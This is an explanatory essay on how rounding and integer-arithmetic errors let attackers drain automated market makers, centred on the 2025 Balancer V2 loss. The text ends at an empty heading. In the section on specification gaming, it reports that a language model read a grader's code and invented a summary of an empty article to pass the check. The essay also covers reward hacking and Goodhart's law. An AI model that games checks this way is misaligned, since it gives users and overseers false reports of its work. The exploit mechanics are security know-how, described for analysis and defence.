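# Rounding and precision exploits in automated market makers as evidence about optimizers and specification gaps

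## Automated market makers and the arithmetic they run on

An automated market maker (AMM) is a program that holds reserves of tokens and quotes trades by a formula instead of matching buyers with sellers. AMMs run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep synchronized, and anyone can trade with one at any time. *A Formal Approach to AMM Fee Mechanisms with Lean 4* (Dessalvi, Bartoletti and Lluch-Lafuente) puts the holdings of Uniswap, one of the best-known AMMs, at about $4 billion in January 2026.

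The same three authors proved theorems about Uniswap's pricing formula and checked them with Lean 4, a program that verifies every step of a proof. In their model, which includes a trading fee, a trader who swaps one token for another and then swaps back always loses money, so nobody should be able to drain a pool by trading back and forth. Attackers have nevertheless drained AMMs this way, including pools of the Balancer protocol in November 2025. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) traces that loss to a rounding error. Balancer's pools used a different formula, but it gave a similar guarantee in theory. Both guarantees hold for real numbers, which can have endless decimal places, but the code that runs a pool computes in integers.

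### Pools, shares and fees

An AMM keeps its tokens in pools. A pool is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that owns assets and runs whenever someone sends it a transaction. Liquidity providers deposit the tokens and receive pool shares in return. A pool share (also called an LP token or, at Balancer, a BPT) is itself a token and represents a fraction of the pool's reserves, so someone who owns 2% of the shares can redeem them for 2% of the reserves. *SoK*, a survey of AMM designs (Xu, Paruch et al., 2021), calls this arrangement "peer-to-pool" because traders deal with the shared reserves and never with one another.

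*Uniswap v2 Core* (Adams, Zinsmeister and Robinson, 2020) describes a fee of 0.30% of what a trader pays in. The fee goes to liquidity providers by staying in the reserves, so each share slowly gains value. A depositor who adds a tenth to the reserves receives new shares equal to a tenth of the existing number. The first depositor has no existing shares to measure against, so Uniswap v2 issues shares equal to the square root of the product of the two deposits. For example, 2 units of one token and 200 of another earn 20 shares.

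Liquidity providers bear the loss from any arithmetic error in a trader's favor. If a trade pays out one token too many, the reserves are one token short and every share is worth slightly less.

### Three pricing formulas

Each of these formulas has an invariant, a quantity that is computed from the reserves and that a trade should leave unchanged or raise. Uniswap v2 uses the product of its reserves x and y, and requires x·y = k. A trader who pays in an amount a therefore receives the amount b that solves (x + a)(y − b) = k, which is b = y·a / (x + a).

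Dessalvi and colleagues work through an example pool that holds 40 units of one token and 60 of another. Without a fee, a trader who pays 10 units of the first token receives 12 of the second, and the product stays at 2,400 (50 × 48). With a 0.3% fee, the formula counts only 9.97 of the 10 units, so the trader receives about 11.97 and the product rises to about 2,401. The price gets worse as the trade gets larger, which traders call slippage. No payment can empty the pool, because the payout b is always less than the reserve y.

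Slippage is a nuisance when both tokens should be worth the same, as two dollar-backed coins should. Egorov (2019), in *StableSwap*, the paper behind the exchange Curve, looked for a formula between two extremes. Under a constant sum, x + y = D, one coin always buys exactly one other coin, but once the market prefers one of them traders can carry off its whole reserve. A constant product never runs dry and charges heavy slippage. Egorov added the two equations together, gave the constant sum a weight, and let that weight shrink as the pool goes out of balance. For two coins the result is

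4A(x + y) + D = 4AD + D³ / (4xy).

The amplification coefficient A controls how flat the price stays when the pool is near balance. Egorov used 100 to illustrate slippage and found 85 best in simulations with three dollar-pegged coins. The invariant D equals the total number of coins when all of them have the same price, so a balanced pool of 1,000 and 1,000 coins has D = 2,000. With A = 100, paying 10 coins into that pool buys about 9.9995 of the other coin, compared with about 9.901 under the constant product formula.

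This flatness requires more computation, because one multiplication gives k but the code has to find D by repeated approximation. In the procedure that *Stableswap pricing mechanism* (2024) describes, the contract solves for D from the current reserves by Newton's method, which starts from a guess and repeatedly corrects it by the remaining error divided by the slope of the curve. The contract then holds D fixed, adds the trader's payment to one reserve, and solves for the other reserve. The trader receives the difference between that reserve's old and new values.

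A constant-product pool spreads its reserves over every price from zero to infinity, so trades never touch much of what it holds. Uniswap's third version, described in *Uniswap v3 Core* (Adams, Zinsmeister and colleagues, 2021), instead lets each provider choose a price range. Liquidity confined to such a range is called a position. While the price is within the range, the position trades like a constant-product pool with larger reserves. When the price leaves the range, the position holds only one of the two tokens and takes no part in trading.

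Ranges must begin and end on ticks, which are price points at whole powers of 1.0001, each 0.01% away from its neighbors. Between ticks the pool follows x·y = k, and the contract records its depth as the liquidity L = √(x·y). When a trade pushes the price across a tick where positions begin or end, the code adds their liquidity to L or subtracts it, then continues the trade. The contract stores L and the square root of the price instead of the reserves. Only one of these changes at a time, because trading within a tick moves the price and crossing a tick changes L. Adams and colleagues chose the pair partly because it avoids some rounding errors. The contract also stores the current tick as a separate whole number, which must always agree with the stored price.

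### Whole numbers in place of fractions

Solidity, the language of most contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, lets programmers declare numbers with a fractional part but not assign values to them. Programmers therefore use fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as integers with an agreed number of digits after the point, much as a shop keeps its books in cents. Token amounts are stored the same way. Ether, Ethereum's own currency, has 18 decimal places, so one ether is 10¹⁸ wei, the smallest unit. Uniswap v2 stores prices with 112 binary digits before the point and 112 after it, so it represents 1.0 as 2¹¹² and 1.5 as 2¹¹² + 2¹¹¹ (*Uniswap-v2 Contract Walk-Through*, a guide on Ethereum's website).

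Truncation is the loss of digits that do not fit, at either the high or the low end of a number. Integer division drops digits at the low end, so 5 / 2 gives 2. ConsenSys' *Integer Division*, a page of advice for contract programmers, recommends scaling up before dividing, so that 5 × 10 / 2 gives 25, which the program treats as 2.5. Dividing first and multiplying afterwards would give 20. Scaling reduces the loss but cannot always eliminate it, since 10 / 3 leaves a remainder however many decimal places the program keeps.

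Overflow occurs when a result is too large for its storage and loses its highest digits. A register with room for four decimal digits turns 9,999 + 2 into 0001, an error about as large as the correct answer. By default, Solidity now aborts a transaction when ordinary arithmetic overflows. It does not check left shifts, which multiply a number by a power of two by moving its binary digits to the left, so digits pushed out of the available space are lost without an error message. Uniswap v2 deliberately lets its timestamps and running price totals overflow and wrap around like the hours on a clock, because the difference between two readings is still correct.

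When a division leaves a fraction, the pool can round the result up or down, and either the user or the pool gains the difference. Take a pool with 1,000 A and 1,000 B that charges no fee and pays only whole tokens. A trader pays 10 A. The exact output is 1,000 × 10 / 1,010, or about 9.901 B. The last column of the table shows what happens if the trader then trades the B straight back for A under the same rounding.

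| Rule | B paid out | Reserves afterwards | Product | A received on the way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 9.901 | 1,010 A, 990.099 B | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Round down | 9 | 1,010 A, 991 B | 1,000,910 | 9 |
| Round up | 10 | 1,010 A, 990 B | 999,900 | 11 |

Rounding down costs the trader 1 A. Rounding up gives the trader a profit of 1 A, which violates the round-trip property that trading one token for another and back never leaves the trader with more than at the start. A 0.3% fee would not prevent this, because it comes to 0.03 A on this trade and the outputs would still round up to 10 B and 11 A.

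A rounding error matters more when fewer units change hands. For a token with 18 decimals, an error of one unit is 10⁻¹⁸ of a token, which is worth far less than the network fee for the transaction. The Uniswap v2 paper (Adams et al.) notes that valuable tokens with no decimal places are poorly suited to the system because rounding errors would make trading infeasible.

The common rule, as Certora puts it, is that rounding should favor the protocol over the user, so outputs round down and required payments round up. Uniswap v2 applies this rule and then checks the outcome. The code that quotes a trade divides integers and drops the fraction. After the tokens have moved, the core contract multiplies the new reserves together and compares the result with the old product. The fee would bring fractions into this comparison, so Adams and colleagues multiplied both sides by 1,000,000 to keep the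 arithmetic in integers, where products are exact. With this check, the toy pool could never pay out 10 B, because the new product of 999,900 is less than the old product of 1,000,000 and the contract would cancel the trade.

A StableSwap pool's invariant, D, is a less exact measure, because the code that computes it also rounds. Suppose a pool with A = 100 holds 1,010 and 990 coins, and Newton's method starts from the guess D = 2,000. The term D³ / (4xy) comes to about 2,000.2, and the method corrects D to about 1,999.9995. If the code works in whole coins, it truncates the term to 2,000, computes a remaining error of zero, and leaves D at 2,000. With 18 decimals the discrepancy is tiny, but it is in the number used to price the next trade. Xu and colleagues observe that AMM protocols typically recalculate the invariant after each trade so that rounding errors do not accumulate. Recalculation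 keeps the stored figure current, but it does not protect the pool when a trade has taken out too much, because the pool continues from the lower value.

Even rounding in the pool's favor can distort the share price. Chen's *Rounding bugs* describes a pool with 1,001 tokens and 1,000 shares. A user redeems 999 shares, worth 999.999 tokens, and receives 999 tokens, which leaves two tokens backing the one remaining share. If someone then deposits one token, the half share they are owed rounds down to zero, and the share is now backed by three tokens. Both steps rounded against the user, yet the share price rose from 1.001 to 3 tokens, because one unit is a large fraction of a nearly empty pool. Uniswap v2 guards against this by permanently locking the first 1,000 smallest units of pool shares. To raise the value of one such unit to $100, an attacker would have to donate $100,000 to the pool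 and leave it there.

### Trading without capital

Ordinary trading seldom brings a large pool close to empty, but a trader can borrow the money needed to push it there with a flash loan, which requires no collateral but must be repaid within the same transaction. Lenders can offer these loans because blockchain transactions are atomic, meaning that either every step in a transaction takes effect or none does. If the borrower does not repay, the whole transaction fails and the ledger shows no loan. Every Uniswap v2 pool offers a version of the flash loan for the usual 0.30% fee. The contract sends out the tokens, lets the recipient's code run, and only then checks the reserves.

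Balancer's second version let a trader string several swaps together and settle with a central vault at the end of the batch. As Certora explains, before settling, the trader could owe the vault pool shares without ever having owned any.

Chen calls flash loans "largely irrelevant" to the root cause of rounding attacks, which seems right, since a pool with sound arithmetic doesn't lose money just because a trader borrowed the funds. But loans and deferred settlement widen the range of states a designer has to consider. They let someone with almost no capital make a pool very small or very lopsided, trade against it in that state, and restore it, all within one transaction. A designer who dismisses a rounding error as negligible is usually assuming a pool of normal size, but the same error can matter in a pool that an attacker has made very small.

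### Intentions, formulas and code

An AMM can go wrong when any two of three things differ: what its designers intend, what they formally state, and what the deployed code does. The designers may intend, for instance, that nobody can take value from liquidity providers by trading back and forth. The formal statement is a property or formula, such as x·y = k over the real numbers. The code computes with integers, in a particular order of operations. A specification is a statement of what a system must do, anywhere from an informal intention to a formal property, and a specification gap is a difference between any two of these three levels.

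A formal statement can leave out something the designers intended, and the code can differ from the formal statement. In 2022 Certora proved that nobody could mint shares in Balancer's stable pools without adding assets to them. The proof was correct, but it placed no limit on rounding in swaps. Dessalvi and colleagues compare their model with Uniswap v2 line by line and treat the code's integer division as equal to the exact fraction, although the code discards the remainder. This is harmless in Uniswap v2 because the remainder stays in the pool, but the same shortcut would hide the error in the toy pool that pays 11 A for 10. The two gaps need different checks, because comparing code with a formula cannot reveal what the formula leaves out, and a proof about the formula cannot reveal that the code rounds the wrong way.

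Researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind devised closely parallel terms for AI systems. Analytics India Magazine lists them as the ideal specification (the "wishes"), the design specification (the "blueprint") and the revealed specification (the "behaviour").

Either gap can go unnoticed for years if nobody searches for it. An optimizer is any process that searches for inputs or behavior that score high on an objective, whether it is a person with a simulator, a search program or a trained AI system. Specification gaming is scoring high on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over. Another simulated robot, meant to learn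 to walk, exploited a bug in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues attributed such cases to a "failure of abstraction" rather than to the bug itself, because the designers had assumed something false about the simulated physics. A designer who reasons in real numbers about integer code makes the same kind of assumption. They also argued that a strong search method may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification, while a weaker one misses it and so behaves more as intended.

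Recent language models game specifications even without a bug to exploit. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if it scores highly but the developers or users did not intend it. Every model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of their eight settings. In one setting, the model had to summarize articles, but one of the files was empty, and the automatic check tested only whether each answer was present and in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code and invented a summary of the missing article.

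An attack on an AMM fits this definition imperfectly. The designers of the block-stacking task gave the robot its objective, whereas an attacker's objective is their own profit, and the pool's code only determines which trades go through. The search is much the same in both cases. The code allows more than its designers intended, and the optimizer looks for whichever allowed actions best serve its objective.

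## What theory says about small errors and a searching opponent

Many theorems about constant-product market makers treat pool balances as real numbers, and the proofs that use integers mostly cover one operation at a time. But an attacker works with integers and can combine as many operations as fit into a transaction.

### Proofs over real numbers

Pusceddu and Bartoletti (2024), in *Formalizing Automated Market Makers in the Lean 4 Theorem Prover*, modeled a slightly simplified Uniswap v2 in which wallets and reserves hold non-negative real numbers. They wanted to verify the economics of the pool as well as its bookkeeping. They proved, for example, that at given outside prices at most one direction of trade can be profitable, and they derived the most profitable trade. If the pool holds r₀ of the token a trader sells and r₁ of the token they buy, and the outside prices are p₀ and p₁,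 the best amount to sell is

√(p₁·r₀·r₁ / p₀) − r₀.

In Pusceddu and Bartoletti's example, the pool holds 6 units of a token worth 4 each and 18 units of a token worth 3 each. The trader's most profitable trade is to sell 3 units of the more expensive token, worth 12, for 6 units of the other, worth 18. Their list of the model's simplifications includes the missing trading fee and the exclusion of pools that hold other pools' shares, but not integer rounding.

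Dessalvi and colleagues added the fee to this Lean library and proved that a single swap always earns more than the same amount split into two swaps. In a pool of 400 and 600 units with a 0.3% fee, selling 100 units at once buys 119.712 units of the other token, while selling 40 and then 60 buys 119.696.

Both results hold for the formula but can change when the pool pays only whole units. If this pool rounds payouts down, both routes pay 119 and the single trade loses its advantage, which does no harm. If it rounds payouts up, the single trade pays 120 and the split trade pays 55 + 66 = 121, so splitting pays more even though the formula and the fee are the same.

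### Proofs about integers

*Formal Specification of Constant Product Market Maker Model and Implementation* (Zhang, Chen and Park, 2018) describes the operations of Uniswap's first version twice, once with exact division and once with the integer division in its code, and bounds the difference. When a trader fixes the payment, the code rounds the exact payout down, so the trader loses less than one unit. When a trader fixes the payout, the code rounds the exact payment down and adds one, so the trader overpays by at most one unit. Rounding favors the pool in both cases, so the product of its reserves ends up at least as high as under the exact formula.

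The project also verified the contract's code against this specification. According to the risk-modeling firm Gauntlet's *Formal verification and incentive simulation as necessary complements in smart contract security*, the verification covered adding and removing liquidity and swapping ether for tokens, and assumed that the token contract was "well-behaved". Uniswap's *Pool Liquidity* page calls it a "lightweight formal verification". The verification closes the gap between formula and code for each function separately.

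Dave, Sjöberg and Sun (2021), in *Towards Verified Price Oracles for Decentralized Exchange Protocols*, write that the 2018 work proved no financial properties. That seems a little severe, since a reserve product that never falls already protects liquidity providers. Their own proof goes further by covering the formula and the code together. They wrote a Uniswap-style contract in DeepSEA, a language whose compiler produces both the executable code and a matching model for the proof assistant Coq. They then proved that the integer product of the reserves rises with every swap, doing the algebra in real numbers and carrying the resulting inequality back to integers. However, the proof that the compiler works correctly was unfinished, and the contract is a rewrite of Uniswap, not the deployed one.

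A more recent tool works on integer code in Move, another language for smart contracts. The running example in *Formal Verification of Imperative First-Class Functions in Move* (2026) is a pool that stores a replaceable pricing function. The prover checks that any function used there meets certain conditions for 64-bit integers in every reachable state. One condition is that a payout never exceeds the reserve. Another compares two calls of the function to check that the price moves in the right direction. A constant-product function without fees meets the conditions.

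Babel, Daian and colleagues (2023), in *Clockwork Finance*, started from the attacker's profit instead. They define extractable value as the largest gain in balance a player can obtain from any valid sequence of blocks, starting from a given ledger state. Their abstract Uniswap model ignores fees and rounding. The executable version, which builds on the verified paths from the 2018 project, includes the rounding in the real trade functions. They ran their models on about 50 million historical swaps from three AMMs, and the final state matched the blockchain exactly.

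In one case, a trader made 76 ether by trading between two exchanges, and the tool found that 123 ether had been available. The formula it derived for the profit, which is about 10²⁰ wei, includes a separate "−1" for the one wei by which the exchange rounds up the trader's payment.

Babel and colleagues can prove upper bounds on such profits, but only for the contracts a user supplies and for added transactions that follow the user's templates. The proof does not cover attacks that need another contract or another kind of transaction.

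### When an error of one unit is harmless

Tranquilli and Gupta (2025), in *Formal State-Machine Models for Uniswap v3 Concentrated-Liquidity AMMs*, studied how rounding errors add up over many trades. In their toy model a trader pays δ units into a reserve of X, and the code sets the other reserve to K / (X + δ), rounded down, where K is the product before the trade. Rounding the reserve down means rounding the payout up, so every error favors the trader. (Tranquilli and Gupta describe this as the structure underlying Uniswap v2, but Uniswap v2 rounds the payout down.)

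One swap provably lowers the product by at most X + δ, where X is the pool's reserve of the token paid in and δ is the amount paid. In the toy pool of 1,000 A and 1,000 B, when a trader pays 10 A and the pool rounds the payout up, the product falls by 100, well within the limit of 1,010. Over n swaps, if neither reserve ever exceeds a bound B, the product falls by at most n·B. With B = 2,000, this limit reaches 1,000,000 after 500 swaps, which is the toy pool's whole product, so it no longer guarantees anything. A small limit on the error per swap therefore protects the pool only if something also limits the number of swaps or offsets each error.

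A trading fee offsets rounding errors on large trades. At 0.3%, the fee on a payout of 333 units is about one unit, so above that size the pool still gains even if it rounds in the trader's favor. Below that size, the rounding error can exceed the fee.

Transaction costs protect against exploits that use small trades when the token's smallest unit is worth little. If ether costs $3,000, a thief who gains one wei per operation needs more than 300 trillion operations to steal a dollar. But if a token costs $100,000 and has eight decimal places, its smallest unit is worth a tenth of a cent, which can exceed the cost of an operation on a cheap network. Chen notes that developers on fast, cheap blockchains with high-value tokens already knew about rounding attacks. An attacker can also spread the fixed part of the cost by packing many operations into one transaction, but must still pay for each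 operation's computation.

An error of at most one unit per operation is therefore harmless under two conditions. The unit must be worth less than the fee plus the cost of the operation, in every state an attacker can create. The error must also affect only the payment where it arose.

### When one unit reprices every share

The second condition depends on the difference between absolute and relative error. Truncating 1,000,000.9 to 1,000,000 and truncating 9.9 to 9 both discard 0.9 units, but the relative error is less than one in a million for the large number and about 9% for the small one. If the truncated number is a payment, only the absolute error matters, because the trader gains or loses 0.9 units in either case. If the code then multiplies by the truncated number, the relative error carries over to the result.

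Suppose a contract values a pool at √(x·y), where x and y are its reserves, and divides by the number of shares to get a share price. In a balanced pool with 3,162 units on each side, losing one unit from x lowers the pool's value by about half a unit, or 0.016%. A pool with x = 10 and y = 1,000,000 has almost the same value, but losing one unit from x lowers it from 3,162 to 3,000, or by about 5%. In general, a small error in x changes the value by about ½·√(y/x) times the error, and this factor grows without limit as x shrinks relative to y.

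The contract now prices every share 5% too low. A buyer gains about 5% on each share, so the size of the pool now limits the profit, rather than the size of the unit. Repetition and transaction costs hardly matter, because one trade can be enough.

Shares can also become so valuable that an error of less than one share is a large sum. Chen describes the theft of about $4.5 million from Radiant Capital, a lending service, in January 2024. The attacker had inflated the value of a share, and the contract rounded down the number of shares deducted for a withdrawal. With shares worth $1,000 each, a user could withdraw $1,999 and give up only one share. The error was still less than one share, as a programmer would have calculated, but it was worth $999. Chen explains that such attacks therefore also work with low-value tokens on blockchains with high transaction fees.

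### Safe steps and unsafe sequences

Some guarantees for single steps extend to sequences. If no swap ever lowers the product of the reserves, then no series of swaps lowers it either. Suppose a trader swaps A for B and then swaps all of that B back. The reserve of B returns to its old level, so the reserve of A must be at least as large as before, and the trader has gained no A. The theorem that Dave and colleagues proved for one swap therefore protects their pool against any number of swaps. The argument works because the product of two integers is exact and the same product limits every swap.

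"Round in favor of the pool" is a weaker rule because it sets which way each operation rounds without naming a quantity that must never fall. The pool belongs to its shareholders, and an attacker can be one of them. Suppose the attacker owns the only share in a pool of 1,000 tokens. Another user deposits 1,999 tokens, which should earn 1.999 shares, but receives only one because the contract rounds down. The pool now holds 2,999 tokens for two shares. The attacker redeems one share for 1,499 tokens, a profit of 499. The contract rounded in the pool's favor at both steps, but the attacker still profited at the other depositor's expense.

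A theft of just under $460,000 from the service Wise Lending, also in January 2024, involved rounding in what looked like the correct direction. Chen concludes from it that "It's not always enough to round against the user." Rounding up the number of shares a user gives up is the usual way to protect a pool. In Chen's example, a borrower has one share worth $1,000, has borrowed $500 against it, and asks to withdraw $1. The contract's safety check subtracts $1 from the collateral and passes, because the remaining $999 easily covers the loan. The accounting code then rounds the withdrawal up to a whole share, which leaves the loan with no collateral. The borrower already has the $500 and can abandon the debt.

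Two functions can also need the same number rounded in opposite directions. Rounding a share price down protects the pool when it buys shares back but loses it money when it sells them. A reviewer who checks only redemptions will find the rounding correct. The exchange Bunni lost money in 2025 because a rounding choice that its developers had considered safe for a single operation was unsafe over a series of operations.

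Errors also accumulate in Tranquilli and Gupta's model because each swap starts from the lowered product left by the last, as in a StableSwap pool that recalculates its invariant. Comparing every swap with the original product would stop the drift, but a fixed standard is awkward to maintain because deposits and withdrawals legitimately change the product.

### An opponent who chooses the state

Suppose a pool's code makes a costly error in one state out of every trillion. A million tests on random states have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, and customers who trade when the pool is in a random state will almost never trigger it. An attacker who can work out which state is faulty, and can afford to put the pool there, will trigger it on the first attempt. Random tests estimate how often the code fails, but they are a poor measure of the worst loss someone can cause on purpose.

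Babel and colleagues use a toy example, with no rounding, to show that the same contracts can be exploitable in one state and not in another. A betting contract takes a stake of 100 ether and pays back 200 if a certain Uniswap pool ever holds more ether than a token called BBT. Suppose the pool holds b tokens and e ether, with b larger than e. If the player's own ether and the pending trades of other users together come to no more than b − e, nobody can win the bet by trading ether into the pool. With enough ether, their own or from a flash loan, a player can place the bet, trade until the pool holds more ether than BBT, collect the money and let the price return.

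Testing against past trades has the same weakness as random testing. The *Clockwork Finance* models reproduced 50 million swaps exactly, which is good evidence that they handled the states real traders had produced, but an attacker may create a state that no trader has had a reason to produce.

Random search can still find a lot. Babel and colleagues sampled transaction orders in blocks small enough to search completely, and typically found 70% or more of the extractable value after trying 1% of the orders. Sampling works well when many choices are nearly as profitable as the best one. It may miss a truncation error, because the error can depend on the exact remainder of a division, and a state one unit away may look normal.

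Within its limits, an exhaustive search does not rely on luck to find an exploit. Tranquilli and Gupta used a model checker, which visits every reachable state of a model, to test small pools for trades that profit from rounding alone. Their results cover only pools and trade sequences within the chosen bounds. The same swap rule can fail outside such bounds, as it does in the toy pool that returns 11 A for 10.

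Proofs can also depend on assumptions about the opponent. Dave and colleagues used Coq to prove a minimum cost for manipulating a pool's price. Raising the price by a fraction ε costs the attacker

R·(√(1+ε) + 1/√(1+ε) − 2),

where R is the reserve of the token they pay in. Doubling the price thus costs about 12% of that reserve. The calculation assumes that the attacker is left holding tokens bought at too high a price. Dave and colleagues point out that with a flash loan the attacker can sell the tokens back in the same transaction, before anyone else can trade, and so need not take this loss. The proof is still correct, but it no longer describes what an attacker would do.

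### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The invariant a pool computes is a measurable proxy for what its designers care about, which is that liquidity providers keep their money. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

The extremal variant of Goodhart's law best describes arithmetic error. A proxy can track the goal under ordinary conditions but stop tracking it at extreme values, as the share price does when one reserve has shrunk to 10 units. In the adversarial variant, someone with a different goal exploits the proxy. An attack on a pool usually combines the two, since the attacker creates the extreme conditions deliberately.

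The regressional variant of Goodhart's law fits less well because Manheim and Garrabrant have random noise in mind. Anyone who picks the option with the highest score tends to pick one whose score contains a favorable error, so when errors are random, the chosen option is worse on average than its score. A trader who searches for the highest payout will likewise find trades where rounding helps. But rounding errors follow fixed rules, so an attacker can calculate them in advance and collect the full amount.

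In the causal variant, someone changes the proxy without changing the thing it normally tracks. With the betting contract, for example, a large trade moves the pool's price but not the price in the wider market. The manipulation would work just as well in exact arithmetic, so better rounding cannot prevent it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares a proxy reward with the true reward across a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. It defines the proxy as hackable if switching from one of these policies to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The paper proves that when every policy is available, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies the same. When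 only a finite number of policies are available, other unhackable proxies can exist.

Under this definition, rounding is dangerous if it can reverse the order of two outcomes. Rounding down a final score can make unequal outcomes tie, but it can't reverse their order. Reversals become possible when the code keeps calculating with a rounded number. For example, 2.9 × 10 = 29 is more than 2 × 11 = 22, but if the code truncates 2.9 to 2 before multiplying, it compares 20 with 22 and ranks them the other way round. A rounded number inside a share price carries this risk because it feeds into further calculations, while a rounded payment is a final result.

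As with specification gaming, the comparison is imperfect because an attacker pursues their own profit, not an objective that the designers set. Skalse and colleagues' theorem also does not imply that every integer market maker is exploitable. A contract can reject any swap that lowers the exact product of its reserves, as Uniswap v2 does. This removes the attacker's harmful actions without requiring a perfect score for all the others.

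## The Balancer V2 loss of November 2025

Uniswap v2 cancels any swap that lowers the product of its reserves, but Balancer V2's stable pools did not check whether a swap lowered their own invariant. On 3 November 2025 an attacker used a rounding error that had been in the code for four years to push that invariant down, and took most of the tokens in several pools. *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), by Trail of Bits, a security firm that had reviewed parts of the code, puts the loss at more than $100 million across nine blockchains.

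### Pools that trade their own shares

The attacker targeted composable stable pools, which hold tokens that should trade one for one or at a known exchange rate. These pools price trades with Egorov's StableSwap formula and its invariant D. A typical pool paired ether with wrapped staked ether. Staked ether is ether that its owner has committed to securing the Ethereum network in return for interest. The interest adds to the value of each wrapped token, so a wrapped token gradually becomes worth more than one ether. If a wrapped token is worth 1.0581 ether, the code multiplies the number of wrapped tokens by 1.0581 before it applies the formula.

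"Composable" means the pool's own shares are among the tokens it trades. In most AMMs, liquidity providers leave through a separate withdrawal function, but in a composable pool they can swap shares for ether, or ether for shares, like any other tokens. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) explains that the price of a share is roughly D divided by the number of shares. Anything that lowers D therefore makes shares cheaper, even if no tokens have left the pool.

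Balancer's central vault let traders owe it shares until the end of a batch of swaps. A trader could therefore sell a pool's shares to it without owning them, receive nearly all of its reserves, trade against what was left, and buy the shares back before settling. According to ForkLog's *Balancer Team Identifies Cause of $128 Million Hack*, Balancer's developers said deferred settlement had let liquidity fall temporarily below a critical minimum. Such a minimum protects a pool only if it also applies during a transaction.

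### A multiplication that always rounded down

Before pricing a trade, the V2 code converts all amounts to a common scale. In the first stable pools, this meant adjusting only for decimal places. To compare a coin with six decimals to one with 18, the code multiplied the first amount by 10¹². The product of two integers is an integer, so this step needed no rounding.

That changed when Balancer's developers added new kinds of pool. A programmer can build a new contract on an old one by replacing ("overriding") a single function and inheriting the rest. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, traced three overrides of the function that supplies the scaling factors. The developers made the first on 16 July 2021 for "meta-stable" pools, the second on 1 September for linear pools, and the third on 20 September for the type they later renamed the composable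 stable pool. The new function multiplied the decimal adjustment by the token's exchange rate. A rate such as 1.0581 produces fractions, and the inherited multiplication discarded them, whichever way the tokens were moving.

The developers knew that the correct rounding direction depends on whether a token is entering or leaving the pool, and they said so in a comment above the multiplication step. They rounded everything down anyway because the effect was "expected to be minimal", and they added that there would be no rounding error unless someone overrode the scaling factor. Brener and colleagues say this warning appeared in an earlier version of the comment, but the code that BlockSec and Certora reproduce still contains it.

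The warning was correct, and the project's later code met the condition it described, so the gap opened without a change to the faulty line. The comment informally specified when the line was safe, but comments do not affect compiled code, and a reviewer who looked only at the new function would have seen nothing wrong. OpenZeppelin had audited the older pools, which lacked the override. Trail of Bits had reported the same rounding behavior in linear pools in October 2021 but could not determine how serious it was.

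Brener and colleagues give an example with 17 of a token's smallest units and a scaling factor of about 1.0581, both typical of the attack transaction they studied. The table shows the same factor applied to two larger amounts.

| Amount | Exact product | Result in the code | Part lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17.99 | 17 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 52.91 | 52 | 1.7% |
| 17,000,000 | 17,988,250.95 | 17,988,250 | 0.000005% |

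The code loses slightly less than one unit in every row. In the first row, that loss removes the entire exchange-rate adjustment, so the code prices the wrapped token at exactly one ether. The last row corresponds to 17 tokens of a coin with six decimals, an ordinary purchase in which nobody would notice the loss. An ordinary customer also has no reason to buy 17 of the smallest units of a token with 18 decimals, which are worth far less than a cent.

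### From a lost fraction to cheap shares

The error hurt the pool in trades where the trader names the amount to receive and the code calculates the payment. Certora explains that the code rounded the requested amount down when it should have rounded it up, so it calculated the payment for slightly less than the trader received. The code then rounded the payment up, as the usual rule requires, but this restored less than one unit.

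In a constant-product pool, a rounding error of less than one unit can lose the pool far more than one unit. Suppose token A has an exchange rate of 1.5 and the pool holds 10 A, which count as 15, and 1,500 B. The product is 22,500. A trader asks for 3 A, which should count as 4.5 and cost 643 B. If the code truncates 4.5 to 4, it charges only 546 B. The half-unit error costs the pool 97 B because A is so scarce in the pool that each unit is worth many B. The pool is left with 7 A, which count as 10.5, and 2,046 B, so the product has fallen to 21,483.

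The same thing happened to D in Balancer's pools once their reserves were nearly empty. Trail of Bits notes that a loss of one wei in the wrong direction may not look significant when a fuzzer first reports it, but it can become profitable in a pool with little liquidity and particular settings. Brener and colleagues add that a well-filled pool had some protection, because the invariant calculation would have failed if a trade had shifted the balances so sharply.

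One such trade lowers D a little, and the code calculates the next trade from the lower value. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reports more than 65 small swaps in a single transaction, with rounding errors of up to 10% per operation. It also notes that no check compared D before and after. The attacker could therefore accumulate the errors within one transaction, during which nobody else could trade or intervene.

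The tokens the attacker gained in these small swaps were worth almost nothing, and the profit came from the pool's shares. As a simplified example, a pool without fees or slippage has 1,000 tokens and 1,000 shares, so each share is worth one token. A trader sells the pool 990 shares on credit from the vault and receives 990 tokens. The pool treats those shares as redeemed, so it now has 10 tokens behind 10 shares, and the price is still one token. If rounding errors then cut the invariant from 10 to 1, a share costs a tenth of a token. The trader buys back the 990 shares they owe for 99 tokens and keeps 891. The original liquidity providers still own 1,000 shares, but only about 100 tokens back them. Rounding errors in a pool of 10 tokens thus lowered the price of all 990 shares the trader owed.

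The published analyses agree on this outline but differ on where the harmful rounding occurred. Barda and colleagues place it in the scaling of the pool's reserves, whereas BlockSec, Certora, and Brener and colleagues place it in the scaling of the amount the trader requests. The second account has better support. BlockSec reports that Balancer's preliminary report confirmed its analysis, and the developers' statement that ForkLog summarizes also refers to trades with a fixed output. *Balancer Exploit Fallout* (Inabinet, 2025) records that some observers on the first day blamed a faulty permission check in the vault instead.

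### Evidence that the attacker tuned the trades

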